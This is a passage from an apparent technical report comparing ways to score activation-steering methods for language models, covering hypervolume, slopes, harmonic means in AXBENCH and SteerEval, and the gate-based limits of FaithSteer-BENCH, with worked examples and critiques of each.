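For method B with *r* = 0, this gives 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.07 × 0.68 = 0.618.

Ranking methods by hypervolume never contradicts dominance. If one setting dominates another, its rectangle contains the other's. So if, for each of method B's settings, method A has one that dominates it, A's region contains B's and its area cannot be smaller. But A can also have the larger area without any of its settings dominating one of B's.

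The formula produces a stepped curve based only on results that testers measured. The alternative, joining the points with straight lines, is defensible for averages. A company could use the weak setting for half of its replies and the medium setting for the other half, and its average results would fall midway between the two points. But each user would still get one kind of reply or the other.

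Joining the points with straight lines favors methods with wide gaps between their settings. With *r* = 0.5, the step areas are 0.218 for A, 0.258 for B and 0.175 for C. If we join the points and start each curve from an unsteered model at (0, 1), the areas become 0.221, 0.294 and 0.270, which moves C from last place to second without any new measurements.

### The reference point

The choice of *r* matters even more. The table gives the step areas for three references.

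| R measured from | Method A | Method B | Method C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.443 | 0.618 | 0.630 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.218 | 0.258 | 0.175 | B |
| 0.7 | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.030 | A |

The winner depends on the reference *r*. C wins if *r* is below about 0.05, B wins if it is between about 0.05 and 0.65, and A wins if it is higher. Raising *r* removes credit for results with heavy damage, so anyone who ranks methods by area has to decide how much damage is acceptable, although readers may take *r* for a technical detail.

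Some researchers calculate the reference point from the methods' scores. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a study of training models toward several goals at once, takes the worst score of any method on each measure and subtracts a tenth of the range. Applied to A, B and C, this puts the reference point at T = 0.235 and R = 0.231, and B beats C by 0.294 to 0.289. Adding a fourth method that ruins the model and hardly steers it, with a single result at (0.02, 0.05), would change the winner. The reference point would drop below zero on both measures, and C would beat B by 0.730 to 0.718. Fixing the reference point before testing avoids this.

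Izawa and colleagues use a related area score for their personas because their curves often cross and double back, which makes comparisons at any single coherence level unstable. For every coherence level from 80 up to the highest that all five steering locations can reach, they take the best trait score available at that level or higher, and average these scores. This is in effect a hypervolume with its coherence reference at 80, cut off at the highest shared level and divided by the width of that range.

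The cut-off at the top can matter as much as the reference. If we score A, B and C this way with a floor of 0.7, the range ends at 0.75, the highest R that C reaches. B then scores highest with 0.65, followed by C with 0.60 and A with 0.45. The ordinary hypervolume with the same floor ranked A first because keeping R close to 1 added to A's score.

On the main version of the score, steering the three heads came first in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The exceptions on Llama were for amplifying the three harmful traits, where steering at a point in the residual stream did best. A second version, which draws the curve more conservatively, puts the heads first in 11 comparisons on Qwen and 10 on Llama. The totals are almost the same, but the individual results are less stable. On Llama, the heads now come first for amplifying evil and sycophancy, but no longer for amplifying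 the "loser" persona.

The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. Three people agreed with its coherence ratings 91.7% of the time, but they compared replies scoring above 80 with replies scoring between 10 and 30. The area score depends on differences among scores from 80 to the top of the range, which they did not test.

### Where researchers use hypervolume

A short search of preprints found no steering benchmark for language models that ranks methods by hypervolume in the strict sense. The measure is more common in multi-objective alignment, where developers adjust a model toward several goals at once. *PARM* (2025), for example, uses it to evaluate methods that adjust a model's replies as it writes them.

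*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) is the nearest case to steering. A reward model scores replies, usually so that developers can train another model on the scores. The study steers its reward model with five different mixes of examples that favour answering a request and examples that favour refusing it. It plots accuracy on requests the model should answer against accuracy on requests it should refuse. The hypervolume, which with two axes is the area under the trade-off curve, rises with the number of examples. Both axes measure things the user wants, so neither measures collateral damage.

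*APEX* (2026) trains an image generator on four goals and uses the original model as the reference point for hypervolume. Each trained model has only one result, so its hypervolume is a single box, the product of its gains on the four measures. One model, trained only to draw legible text, raised its text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, but its hypervolume was 0.00 because its image quality fell from 4.07 to 4.06 and its aesthetics score from 5.39 to 5.32. The study's own method improved all four measures and had a hypervolume of 4.49.

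That may suit a project that aims to improve everything, but it would not work for most steering. If the reference were the unsteered model, with R at 1, all nine settings of A, B and C would score zero, because each does some damage.

### Settings nobody would use, and methods with only one

The area under a trade-off curve covers a range of steering strengths, but a company usually deploys only one. With *r* = 0, method C beats B by 0.012, but 0.030 of C's score comes from its strong setting, which removes 70% of the model's off-target performance. Without that setting, C would score 0.600 and B would win.

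Adding settings can raise a step area but never lower it, so methods tested at more settings have an advantage. Suppose testers add a very weak setting for B, at (0.25, 0.97). B's area with *r* = 0 rises from 0.618 to 0.635, enough to overtake C, although B's other settings are unchanged. Izawa and colleagues tried 13 strengths for the heads and 11 for the residual stream, and extended the range when a trait score had not yet peaked. This was sensible because steering a few heads has a more gradual effect, but a benchmark should check that the extra settings do not account for the result.

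Prompting has the opposite problem. Yang and colleagues point out that it has no explicit way to adjust strength continuously, and a benchmark may test only one prompt. Suppose a prompt scores (0.70, 0.82). It dominates B's medium setting and comes close to B's highest T with much less damage. With *r* = 0, its area is 0.574 and B's is 0.618, and B stays ahead at every higher reference. Many companies would choose the prompt over any of B's settings, but it ranks behind B by area because it has only one result.

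Testers can write several prompts that ask for different amounts of the target, as VALUEFLOW does with its four grades, but the results may still bunch together. *MATO* (2026) varied the balance between helpfulness and humour in six steps. Methods that put the balance into the prompt scored well overall, but their results were poorly spread along the frontier. The missing intermediate settings are a problem for users who want fine control over the balance, but not for those who want one good setting.

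### Slope as a summary

Tan and colleagues, whose work Braun builds on, define steerability as the slope of a different curve, which plots the target behaviour against steering strength. Like the rule that uses only T, this score does not measure damage. If we number the three settings of each invented method 1, 2 and 3 and fit a straight line to each method's T values, the slopes are 0.075 for A, 0.110 for B and 0.175 for C.

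A slope is useful for comparing targets under one method, such as whether a model is easier to steer toward honesty or humour. A comparison between methods also depends on the units of strength. If someone made A's steering vector ten times longer and divided its strengths by ten, A's slope would rise to 0.75 and A would rank first, although every reply would be the same.

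## What does a harmonic mean reward, and what does it hide?

A slope ignores damage, and an area can give credit for settings nobody would use. A benchmark can avoid both problems by giving each setting one score that includes damage, then judging each method at its best setting. AXBENCH does this with a harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For a target score T and retained performance R, that is:

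H = 2 / (1/T + 1/R) = 2TR / (T + R)

H lies between the two scores and closer to the lower one. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.50 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. If one score is zero, the first form of the formula divides by zero, so H is usually set to 0, the value it approaches as either score shrinks toward zero. A method that fails completely on one measure therefore cannot make up for it on the other.

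The alternative, an arithmetic mean, rewards doing nothing. A method that leaves the model untouched has T = 0 and R = 1, so it would score 0.5 with an arithmetic mean but 0 with a harmonic mean.

### How AXBENCH scores a method

Wu and colleagues took AXBENCH's target concepts from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that break a model's activations into many components, each of which ideally responds to one recognizable concept. Each target concept is a short description that a language model wrote for one of these components, such as "references to academic papers and their formatting". One way to steer the model is to add a component's direction to its activations. AXBENCH has four tasks of 500 concepts each, covering two layers of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model and two layers of a 9-billion-parameter one.

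For each concept, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions from AlpacaEval, which contains ordinary user requests unrelated to the concept. The model answered each one at 14 steering strengths, writing up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). An LLM judge, gpt-4o-mini, gave every response three grades, each 0, 1 or 2. The concept grade measures how well the response incorporates the concept, the instruction grade how closely it relates to the request, and the fluency grade how natural the writing is. They used five of the instructions to choose the strength for each concept and the other five for the final score.

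The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

S = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency), or 0 if any grade is 0

Because S also selects the strength, the harmonic mean affects how hard each method steers as well as where it ranks.

Wu and colleagues arrived at three separate grades by trial and error. When the judge gave one overall grade, it usually did not penalize a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They added the fluency grade because a model could otherwise score well with disconnected words related to both the concept and the request.

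With three grades of 0, 1 or 2, a response can get only five different scores.

| Grades, in any order | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.00 | 1.33 |

Of the 27 possible combinations of grades, 19 include a zero and therefore score 0. They do so only because the lowest grade is numbered 0. If the judge used 1, 2 and 3 for the same three levels, the response in the last row would have grades of 3, 3 and 1 and a harmonic mean of 1.80, slightly below the 2.00 for a response with the middle grade on everything.

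### Average scores and win rates

The table gives results for seven of the methods, averaged over the four tasks. LoReFT and LoRA fine-tune the model by training a small number of added parameters. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make the model express it. Difference-in-means subtracts average activations, as described at the start of this report. The supervised steering vector is trained only to make the model express the concept.

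| Method | Average score (0 to 2) | Win rate against SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 34.3% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting works best, followed by fine-tuning, and that SAEs are not competitive. But the averages hide a large difference between the two models. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.57 and 0.52. At the smaller model's earlier layer, the two methods were fairly close (0.698 and 0.633).

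The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method scores higher than the SAE, with a tie counting as half a win. (The paper's text gives 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for difference-in-means. Both differ from its table, and 88.0% would put ReFT-r1 ahead of LoRA.) Win rates don't reflect the size of each win, so they can rank methods differently than the averages do. At that same early layer, LoReFT had a higher average than prompting (0.701 against 0.698) but a lower win rate (88.9% against 90.0%).

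The supervised steering vector's results show how often SAEs failed completely. At the later layer of the smaller model, the vector averaged 0.001, so it must have scored zero on almost all 500 concepts. Its win rate against SAEs was still 32.0%. Nearly all of that must have come from ties at zero, which count as half a win, so the SAEs must also have scored zero on about 63% of the concepts. The vector almost never beat the SAEs, even though a 32% win rate suggests that it sometimes did.

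Wu and colleagues plotted concept grades against instruction grades at different steering strengths. As strength increased, the instruction grade fell steadily. The concept grade rose and then fell when they steered at earlier layers, and mostly kept rising at later ones. At any given instruction grade, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept grade of the methods with adjustable strength, so its lead over them doesn't depend on how the harmonic mean weighs concept against instruction. However, the plot leaves out fluency. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength setting in AXBENCH, so the curves can't show how they would compare at other strengths.

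### Too weak or too strong

An overall score of zero does not show what went wrong. Wu and colleagues asked a model to explain natural selection while steering it toward "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". With ReFT-r1 at strength 0.2, the model began a sensible explanation, but the judge found no trace of the concept and gave the response a concept grade of 0. At strength 1.2, the model wrote about picnics, laughter and gentle breezes and did not mention natural selection. Both responses score zero overall, though a developer would need to strengthen the steering in the first case and weaken it in the second.

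The individual grades should distinguish the two responses, but in this example the paper lists the same grades for both: 0 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. The caption describes the second response as fluent but irrelevant, so either the judge made a serious mistake or somebody copied the wrong grades. The harmonic mean is zero either way, so the error would not show up in the overall score.

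### Balance and the price of steering

For the invented methods A, B and C, the best scores under each kind of mean are:

| Method | Best arithmetic mean | Best harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.705 (strong) | 0.613 (strong) |
| B | 0.725 (medium) | 0.717 (medium) |
| C | 0.725 (medium) | 0.703 (medium) |

B and C tie on the arithmetic mean because their medium settings have the same total, 0.65 + 0.80 and 0.85 + 0.60. The harmonic mean puts B first because its two scores are closer together. If M is the arithmetic mean of T and R, the formula for H can be rewritten as:

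H = M − (T − R)² / (4M)

The harmonic mean is thus the ordinary average minus a penalty for imbalance. The penalty is 0.008 for B's medium setting and 0.022 for C's. It is 0.092 for A's strong setting, which does little damage but also steers weakly.

Steering and retained performance are interchangeable in H. Swapping C's medium scores to get T = 0.60 and R = 0.85 would leave H at 0.703. The company with the advice service might strongly prefer one result to the other, because the original scores mean losing 40% of the model's off-target performance and the swapped scores mean losing 15%.

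H also sets a price for steering, which we can find by asking how much R a method can give up in return for a small gain in T. The slopes of H are:

∂H/∂T = 2R² / (T + R)²

∂H/∂R = 2T² / (T + R)²

The harmonic mean's partial derivative with respect to T, divided by its partial derivative with respect to R, is (R/T)². A small increase in T therefore raises the harmonic mean as much as an increase in R that is (R/T)² times as large, so the trade-off between the two depends on the method's current scores.

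| Setting | T | R | Units of R that one small unit of T is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weak | 0.30 | 0.99 | 10.9 |
| A, strong | 0.45 | 0.96 | 4.6 |
| B, medium | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| C, medium | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| C, strong | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.1 |

At C's strong setting, the formula rewards preserving what is left of the model, since it takes a gain of ten units in T to offset a loss of one unit in R. At A's weak setting, it rewards raising T even at the expense of R, since a gain of 0.01 in T offsets a loss of about 0.11 in R.

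The effect can be large. Suppose a fourth method has T = 0.40 and R = 0.60. Its harmonic mean is 0.480, higher than the 0.460 of A's weak setting, although it steers only slightly more than A and loses 40% of the model's off-target performance, compared with A's 1%. Its R could fall to about 0.54 before the two methods tied. Eliminating A's remaining damage would not close the gap, because with T still at 0.30 its harmonic mean would rise only to 0.462.

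A harmonic mean penalizes failure on any measure, but it depends mainly on the lowest score. When steering is weak, the lowest score is the target score, so damage reduces the mean only slightly. Comparisons between weak methods therefore need the most care, because a small difference in target score can outweigh a large difference in damage.

The number of quality scores also affects how much loss in R a gain in T can offset. AXBENCH has one grade for the concept and two for the quality of the response. If we imitate this by counting R twice, the formula becomes 3 / (1/T + 2/R), and a small gain in T offsets half as much loss in R as before. B still comes first, with 0.743, but A moves ahead of C by 0.697 to 0.692, and C's best setting changes from medium to weak. Adding another quality grade to a benchmark therefore makes it favor more cautious steering, even if the new grade measures almost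 the same thing as an existing one.

### The order of averaging

A benchmark has to combine grades across responses as well as across measures, and the order can change the result. Suppose a method produces two responses. The first talks about the concept but ignores the request, so it gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. The second answers the request but leaves out the concept, so it gets 0, 2 and 2.

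Taking the harmonic mean of each response's grades gives two zeros, which average to 0. Averaging each grade across the two responses first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. A method that included some of the concept in a partly relevant answer every time would also score 1.2, but this method failed completely both times, in different ways.

Averaging each grade across responses before taking the harmonic mean never gives a lower score than taking the harmonic mean for each response and then averaging. The two scores are equal when every response has the same grades, and they differ when a method succeeds on different measures in different responses. For a benchmark meant to measure whether steering works without damage, taking the harmonic mean for each response is better, because a user needs successful steering and no damage within a single response.

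Wu and colleagues do not say explicitly whether AXBENCH combines the grades before or after averaging, although their description suggests that it combines them for each response. If so, the average scores also imply a minimum share of complete failures, or responses that score zero. Every other response scores at least 1, so a method with an average of 0.543 must have scored zero on at least 45.7% of its responses. The minimum is 10.6% for prompting, 76.1% for difference-in-means and 83.5% for SAEs. On this reading, differences in the average scores mostly reflect how often a method avoids complete failure rather than how good its successful responses are.

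### Damage that does not show in the response

Unlike R, AXBENCH's quality grades cover only what is visible in a single response. For the instruction grade, the judge is told to consider only whether the response is on topic, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness", so the grade does not measure whether the response is true.

In one published SAE response, the steered model was asked to explain natural selection. Instead, it called natural selection "a resounding success" and thanked the participants, as if it were an organized event. The judge gave the response 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2. A ReFT-r1 response received the same grades for describing colourful birds in a meadow, which also didn't explain natural selection.

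The warm model that agreed the Earth is flat could do even better, receiving AXBENCH's maximum score of 2.0, because its reply is empathetic, on topic and fluent. If the original model's correction included a slightly awkward expression of sympathy, it might get 1 for the concept and 2 for the other two grades, and its harmonic mean of 1.5 would rank it below the false answer.

The benchmark also misses most damage to safety. AlpacaEval consists of ordinary requests, so it seldom shows when a model no longer tends to refuse dangerous ones. Adding harmful requests would not be enough, because the judge's rubric does not penalize instructions for building a bomb if they are on topic and fluent. Lost mathematical ability or factual knowledge would also go unnoticed unless it made the response irrelevant or hard to read.

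AXBENCH is still a useful test of whether a method can produce a fluent, relevant response containing the concept, since methods that score badly have usually failed to do so. But a high score doesn't show that the model is otherwise undamaged.

### SteerEval

SteerEval, introduced by Xu and colleagues, uses the same three measures as AXBENCH and also takes their harmonic mean, but it grades responses from 0 to 4. The extra steps matter more than the larger maximum, since doubling every grade would not change a ranking. A judge who sees a faint trace of the concept can give it 1 out of 4, and if the other two grades are perfect, the response scores 2.0, or half the maximum. In AXBENCH, the lowest non-zero concept grade with two perfect grades gives three-quarters of the maximum.

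The benchmark covers three domains (personality, sentiment and language features), each at three levels of detail. The first level specifies what to express, such as enthusiasm, the second how to express it, such as by celebrating, and the third which words to use, such as "hooray". Each level of each domain has eight concepts, with 30 test questions per concept and five more for choosing the steering strength.

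Xu and colleagues publish the concept score next to the harmonic mean, so readers can see what the combined score hides. For first-level personality targets on Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means and a prompt with three examples both score 3.10 on the harmonic mean, but their concept scores are 3.16 and 2.71, respectively. Difference-in-means steers more strongly, and the prompt compensates with better responses.

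The two scores can also favour different methods. For first-level sentiment on the same model, RePS, which trains a steering vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, has a higher concept score than the three-example prompt (3.27 against 2.97) but a lower harmonic mean (3.21 against 3.35). On Qwen-2.5-7B, both methods have a concept score of 2.93 for this target, but the prompt has a higher harmonic mean (3.27 against 2.76). Readers need the concept score to see that the methods steered equally well here, and the harmonic mean to see that RePS did more damage.

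A harmonic mean measures the quality of the result without showing how much of it came from steering, so the unsteered model's score matters too. On first-level sentiment, Gemma scored 1.61 without any steering because many of its ordinary responses already expressed the requested sentiment. A method that scored 1.61 there would have achieved nothing, but the same score would be a real improvement on third-level sentiment, where the unsteered model scored 0.00.

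At the third level, the zero rule applied to many activation methods. The table averages the published Gemma-2-9B results across the three domains.

| Method | First level | Third level |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.12 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 1.92 |
| Difference-in-means | 3.00 | 0.09 |

All four methods score nearly the same when the target is general, but difference-in-means almost never produces a specific word. Its average over all three levels is 1.98, which could suggest that it works moderately well at every level. Its third-level scores also don't show damage, because the harmonic mean is zero whenever a response lacks the required word, whether the rest is excellent or unreadable. Xu and colleagues report that stronger steering often damaged responses at this level without producing the word, and a developer would need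 the separate grades to see that.

SteerEval's figures also indicate that Xu and colleagues calculated a harmonic mean for each response, then averaged the results. On third-level personality, unsteered Gemma had an average concept score of 0.05 and a harmonic mean of 0.06. If they had averaged the grades first, good scores for instruction following and fluency would have raised the harmonic mean to about 0.15. The lower figure is consistent with most responses having a harmonic mean of zero.

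### Keeping the concept score separate

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses AXBENCH's three grades but takes the harmonic mean of only two, instruction and fluency, and reports the concept score separately. Steering appears on one axis and response quality on the other, as in the trade-off curves of the previous section, so the formula no longer determines how much lost quality a gain in steering can offset.

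Mancelle-3B is a model that receives steering signals through a separate channel instead of reading them as part of the text. The comparison with existing methods used three other models, steered with difference-in-means at 12 strengths, with 100 concepts and ten instructions for each. The table shows some of the results as a concept score followed by a quality score, both from 0 to 2.

| Strength | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-3B | SmolLM3-3B |
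|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28, 1.44 | 0.29, 1.77 | 0.29, 1.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.50, 1.01 | 0.31, 1.78 | 0.32, 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.82, 0.25 | 0.33, 1.77 | 0.34, 1.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.93, 0.12 | 0.44, 1.62 | 0.61, 1.10 |
| 1.5 | 1.02, 0.06 | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.04, 0.05 | 0.97, 0.47 | 0.89, 0.19 |
| 6 | 1.11, 0.03 | 0.83, 0.06 | 0.27, 0.01 |

On Pythia, the concept score keeps rising long after the responses stop making sense. At strength 6 it is 1.11, but the quality score is 0.03. Castillo and colleagues explain that the judge is detecting material related to the concept in text that is no longer coherent. On SmolLM3, very strong steering destroys even the concept-related material, and the concept score falls to 0.27, slightly below its unsteered level.

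A harmonic mean of all three grades would correctly give Pythia at strength 6 a very low score, but it would also give one to a model that wrote perfectly and almost never mentioned the concept. The separate scores make the two easy to tell apart.

The choice of rule also changes which steering strength is best. The concept score is highest at strengths of 6 for Pythia, 2 for Qwen and 1.5 for SmolLM3. Castillo and colleagues later tried to undo the steering with adversarial prompts, and for that experiment they chose the strengths with the highest harmonic mean of concept and fluency. Those were 0.2 for Pythia (a thirtieth of the first value), 1.5 for Qwen and 0.8 for SmolLM3.

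The second rule is much more sensible here, but a harmonic mean can reward a large loss of quality when steering is weak, as it does with Pythia. Raising the steering strength from 0 to 0.2 increases Pythia's concept score from 0.28 to 0.50 but lowers its quality score by 30%, from 1.44 to 1.01. The harmonic mean of the two averages still rises from 0.47 to 0.67. Someone who needed reliable responses might reasonably prefer not to steer Pythia this way.

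Separate concept and quality scores do not always produce a winner. At its strongest setting, Mancelle-3B scored 1.31 for concept and 1.19 for quality, while prompting Qwen gave 1.19 and 1.70. The difference in concept scores was within the noise, but Qwen's responses were clearly better. The harmonic mean of each pair of averages would be 1.25 for Mancelle-3B and 1.40 for Qwen. Because these are different models and Qwen had far more training, the comparison is more useful for choosing a system than for judging which steering method is better.

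Castillo and colleagues state that they combine instruction and fluency for each response before averaging, and their results show that this order affects the score. For SmolLM3 at strength 1.5, the average instruction grade was 1.18 and the average fluency grade was 0.25. Combining those averages would give a quality score of 0.41, but the score calculated response by response was 0.30.

### Judges and zeros

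Because of the zero rule, a small grading error can change the score a lot. If the other two AXBENCH grades are both 2, changing the third from 1 to 2 raises the score from 1.5 to 2.0. Changing it from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1.5, three times the increase. A harmonic mean therefore depends heavily on whether the judge can tell a very poor result from a complete failure.

Castillo and colleagues compared 150 human ratings on each measure with those of their judge, gpt-5.6-luna, a newer model than the one in AXBENCH. The judge's grade matched the human grade 60.0% of the time for concept, 52.7% for instruction and 42.0% for fluency. In 27 cases, only one of the two gave a zero for concept. People gave 22 responses a zero for instruction, but the judge gave a zero to only one of them and the highest grade to ten.

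For those 21 responses, the human instruction grade would have made the harmonic mean zero, while the judge's grade would have allowed a positive score if the other grades were also above zero. The human grades are an imperfect standard too, since people agreed with one another on the instruction grade only 35.3% of the time, less often than they agreed with the judge. Castillo and colleagues consider the judge good enough to reveal meaningful differences between methods, and it probably is for the large differences in their results. But when two methods are close, their order under a harmonic mean may depend on a few uncertain choices between a grade of 0 and a grade of 1.

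## What happens when safety and accuracy are hard limits?

A harmonic mean lets a higher target score make up for some damage, as long as no score is zero. With hard limits, the benchmark sets a minimum for each off-target test and discards every setting that misses one. Each method then gets the highest target score among its remaining settings:

Score = highest Tᵢ for which Rᵢₖ ≥ rₖ on every test *k*

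Here *i* is a setting, Rᵢₖ is the performance that setting retains on test *k*, and rₖ is the minimum, or floor, for that test. Methods A, B and C have only one R per setting, so they need only one floor.

| Floor on R | Method A | Method B | Method C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.45 (strong) | none qualifies | none qualifies | A |
| 0.75 | 0.45 (strong) | 0.65 (medium) | 0.60 (weak) | B |
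| 0.60 | 0.45 (strong) | 0.72 (strong) | 0.85 (medium) | C |

C wins when the floor is 0.60 or lower, B when it is above 0.60 and up to 0.90, and A when it is above 0.90 and up to 0.99. No setting qualifies above 0.99. A benchmark can still rank a method with no qualifying setting by giving it a score of 0, because the unsteered model, with T = 0 and R = 1, always meets the floor.

### What a limit protects and what it ignores

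A hard limit prevents a large target gain from making up for a safety failure. Suppose C's medium setting steered perfectly (T = 1) but still had an R of 0.60. Its harmonic mean would be 0.75, which would rank it first, above B's best of 0.717. A floor of R = 0.75 would still exclude it. That is the right result for some kinds of damage. For example, a company that wants more empathetic replies would not accept bomb-making instructions in exchange.

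However, damage doesn't lower the score of a setting that meets the floor. With a floor of 0.60, C's medium setting (0.85, 0.60) beats a method at (0.84, 0.99), which steers almost as well and does almost no damage. The rule also treats all settings below the floor alike. If the floor is 0.75, an R of 0.74 disqualifies a setting just as an R of 0.05 does.

A small change in the floor can therefore have a large effect. C's medium setting has an R of exactly 0.60, so raising the floor to 0.61 cuts C's score from 0.85 to 0.60 and puts B first. Readers can spot such cases if the benchmark publishes R for each winning setting and for the settings that narrowly missed the floor.

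### The three gates of FaithSteer-BENCH

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests activation steering against three sets of limits, called gates. All the tests are multiple choice. The control score is the average probability the model gives to the answer showing the target behaviour.

| Gate | Requirements |
|---|---|
| 1. Control | Control score of at least 0.70, at least 0.15 above the unsteered model; accuracy on the target questions up by at least 0.05; variance of at most 0.020 |
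| 2. Utility | Average loss of at most 0.02 on four tests of general ability (RACE, MMLU, OpenBookQA and GLUE) |
| 3. Robustness | At least 80% of the control score retained in the worst stress test |

The benchmark covers eight behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and survival instinct, and four ways of finding a steering vector. Refusal is the only behaviour with results for all six stress tests, and only for two of the methods. One is CAA, which SteeringSafety also tested. The other, ITI, trains a classifier to distinguish activations with the target behaviour from those without it, then steers along the direction the classifier finds.

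| Model | Method | Control score, unsteered and steered | Change in general ability | Worst share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | CAA | 0.65, 0.77 | +0.0150 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B | ITI | 0.65, 0.77 | −0.1125 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-13B | CAA | 0.67, 0.75 | −0.0050 | 0.64 |
| Llama-2-13B | ITI | 0.67, 0.75 | −0.0600 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAA | 0.62, 0.66 | −0.0175 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ITI | 0.62, 0.65 | −0.0725 | 0.75 |
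| Gemma-7B | CAA | 0.42, 0.58 | +0.0025 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-7B | ITI | 0.42, 0.64 | −0.0525 | 0.72 |

All eight combinations fail Gate 1. CAA passes Gate 2 on every model, while ITI passes it on none. Only CAA on Gemma passes Gate 3. Ding and colleagues usefully report all three verdicts for every combination, even after a failure at Gate 1. A single overall verdict would have been "fail" eight times, hiding the clear difference in utility between CAA and ITI.

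The Gate 1 failures have different causes. The gate requires both a control score of at least 0.70 and a minimum gain, so the gain a model needs depends on its starting score. Llama-2-7B starts at 0.65 and needs 0.15 more, while Gemma starts at 0.42 and needs 0.28 more. ITI on Gemma produced the largest gain of the eight (0.22) and raised accuracy on the refusal questions from 32% to 74%, but its control score reached only 0.64. CAA on Gemma met every requirement except the minimum control score.

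The variance limit also rules out some useful methods. The paper describes this variance in two ways, but its published values fit only one, the variance across questions in how much steering changes the probability. (At 78% accuracy, the variance of right and wrong answers would be about 0.17, but the paper gives 0.05.) Suppose a method adds 0.40 to the probability on half of the questions and changes nothing on the rest. Its average gain is 0.20 and no question gets worse, but its variance is 0.04, twice the limit.

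None of the 128 combinations in the published results without stress (eight behaviours, four methods and four models) meets all four requirements of Gate 1. The closest is CAA on the hallucination questions with Gemma, which has a control score of 0.80 and a variance of 0.02 but a gain of 0.14 instead of the required 0.15. When nothing passes a gate, developers can learn from it that no method is ready, but not which method is best.

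Gate 2 limits the average loss across tests to 0.02, so a better result on one test can offset a worse result on another. CAA on Qwen lost 0.04 on GLUE and 0.02 on MMLU, but it passed because its average loss was 0.0175. It would have failed if the limit had applied to each test separately.

### A ratio that favours weak control

The stress tests in Gate 3 include a role for the model to play, a rule that conflicts with the target, different labels for the answers, a Chinese translation, and a vector built from a tenth of the data. The hardest test was Base64, which encodes the question as a string of letters and digits. It lowered the control score to between 0.46 and 0.51 in all eight combinations, about the score from guessing between two answers.

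Gate 3 divides the control score under stress by the normal control score. CAA on Llama-2-7B fell from 0.77 to 0.51, keeping 66% of its score, and failed. CAA on Gemma fell from 0.58 to 0.48, keeping 83%, and passed. Gemma's score under stress was slightly lower than Llama's, but it kept a larger share because its normal score was also lower.

A method whose control score drops to 0.50 under stress passes Gate 3 only if its normal control score is 0.625 or lower, which fails Gate 1. The two gates together would therefore reject any such method, but the separate verdict of "robust" is misleading here. Setting a minimum for the control score under stress, or for the gain over an unsteered model given the same encoded questions, would avoid this.

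The result also depends heavily on the Base64 stress test, without which seven of the eight combinations would pass Gate 3. The models may have been unable to read the encoded questions, in which case the test is weak evidence about steering. Ding and colleagues deliberately use the worst result because a deployed system should not collapse under any one condition. This is sound, but it makes the choice of conditions as important as the threshold.

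### Choosing the strength before or after applying the limit

FaithSteer-BENCH sets each method's strength by maximizing control on a separate calibration set, and tests utility only afterwards. (An appendix says that the search also balanced strength against coherence, but the formal selection rule uses only control.)

This procedure would pick the strong setting for every invented method, because T is highest there. The R values would be 0.96 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.30 for C. With a floor of 0.75, only A would pass, with a T of 0.45. But B's medium setting also meets the floor and has a T of 0.65. If the benchmark applied the floor first and then chose the strongest qualifying setting, B would win. B fails when the setting is chosen first only because its strong setting falls below the floor.

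Something similar may have happened to ITI. On the two Llama models and Qwen, Ding and colleagues used it at strength 20, chosen for control alone from a range that went up to 24 in steps of 2, and general ability fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. A weaker setting might have kept most of the control and met the utility limit. They report general ability only at the chosen strength, so their results don't rule this out.

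Ding and colleagues have a good reason to fix one strength per method, since a company is unlikely to retune its model for every kind of prompt. But a benchmark can still come closer to what a careful developer would do by applying the utility limit on the calibration set, choosing one strength there, and keeping it for all later tests.

### Moving a gate from 75 to 90

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) applies its limits while choosing the steering strength. Its method, CCS, starts with the difference between the average activation for the target concept and the average for all concepts in the dataset. It then keeps only the part that lies along directions where the target's examples vary more than those of the other concepts. This is meant to remove incidental features of the examples, such as topic or writing style, that would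 otherwise end up in the steering vector.

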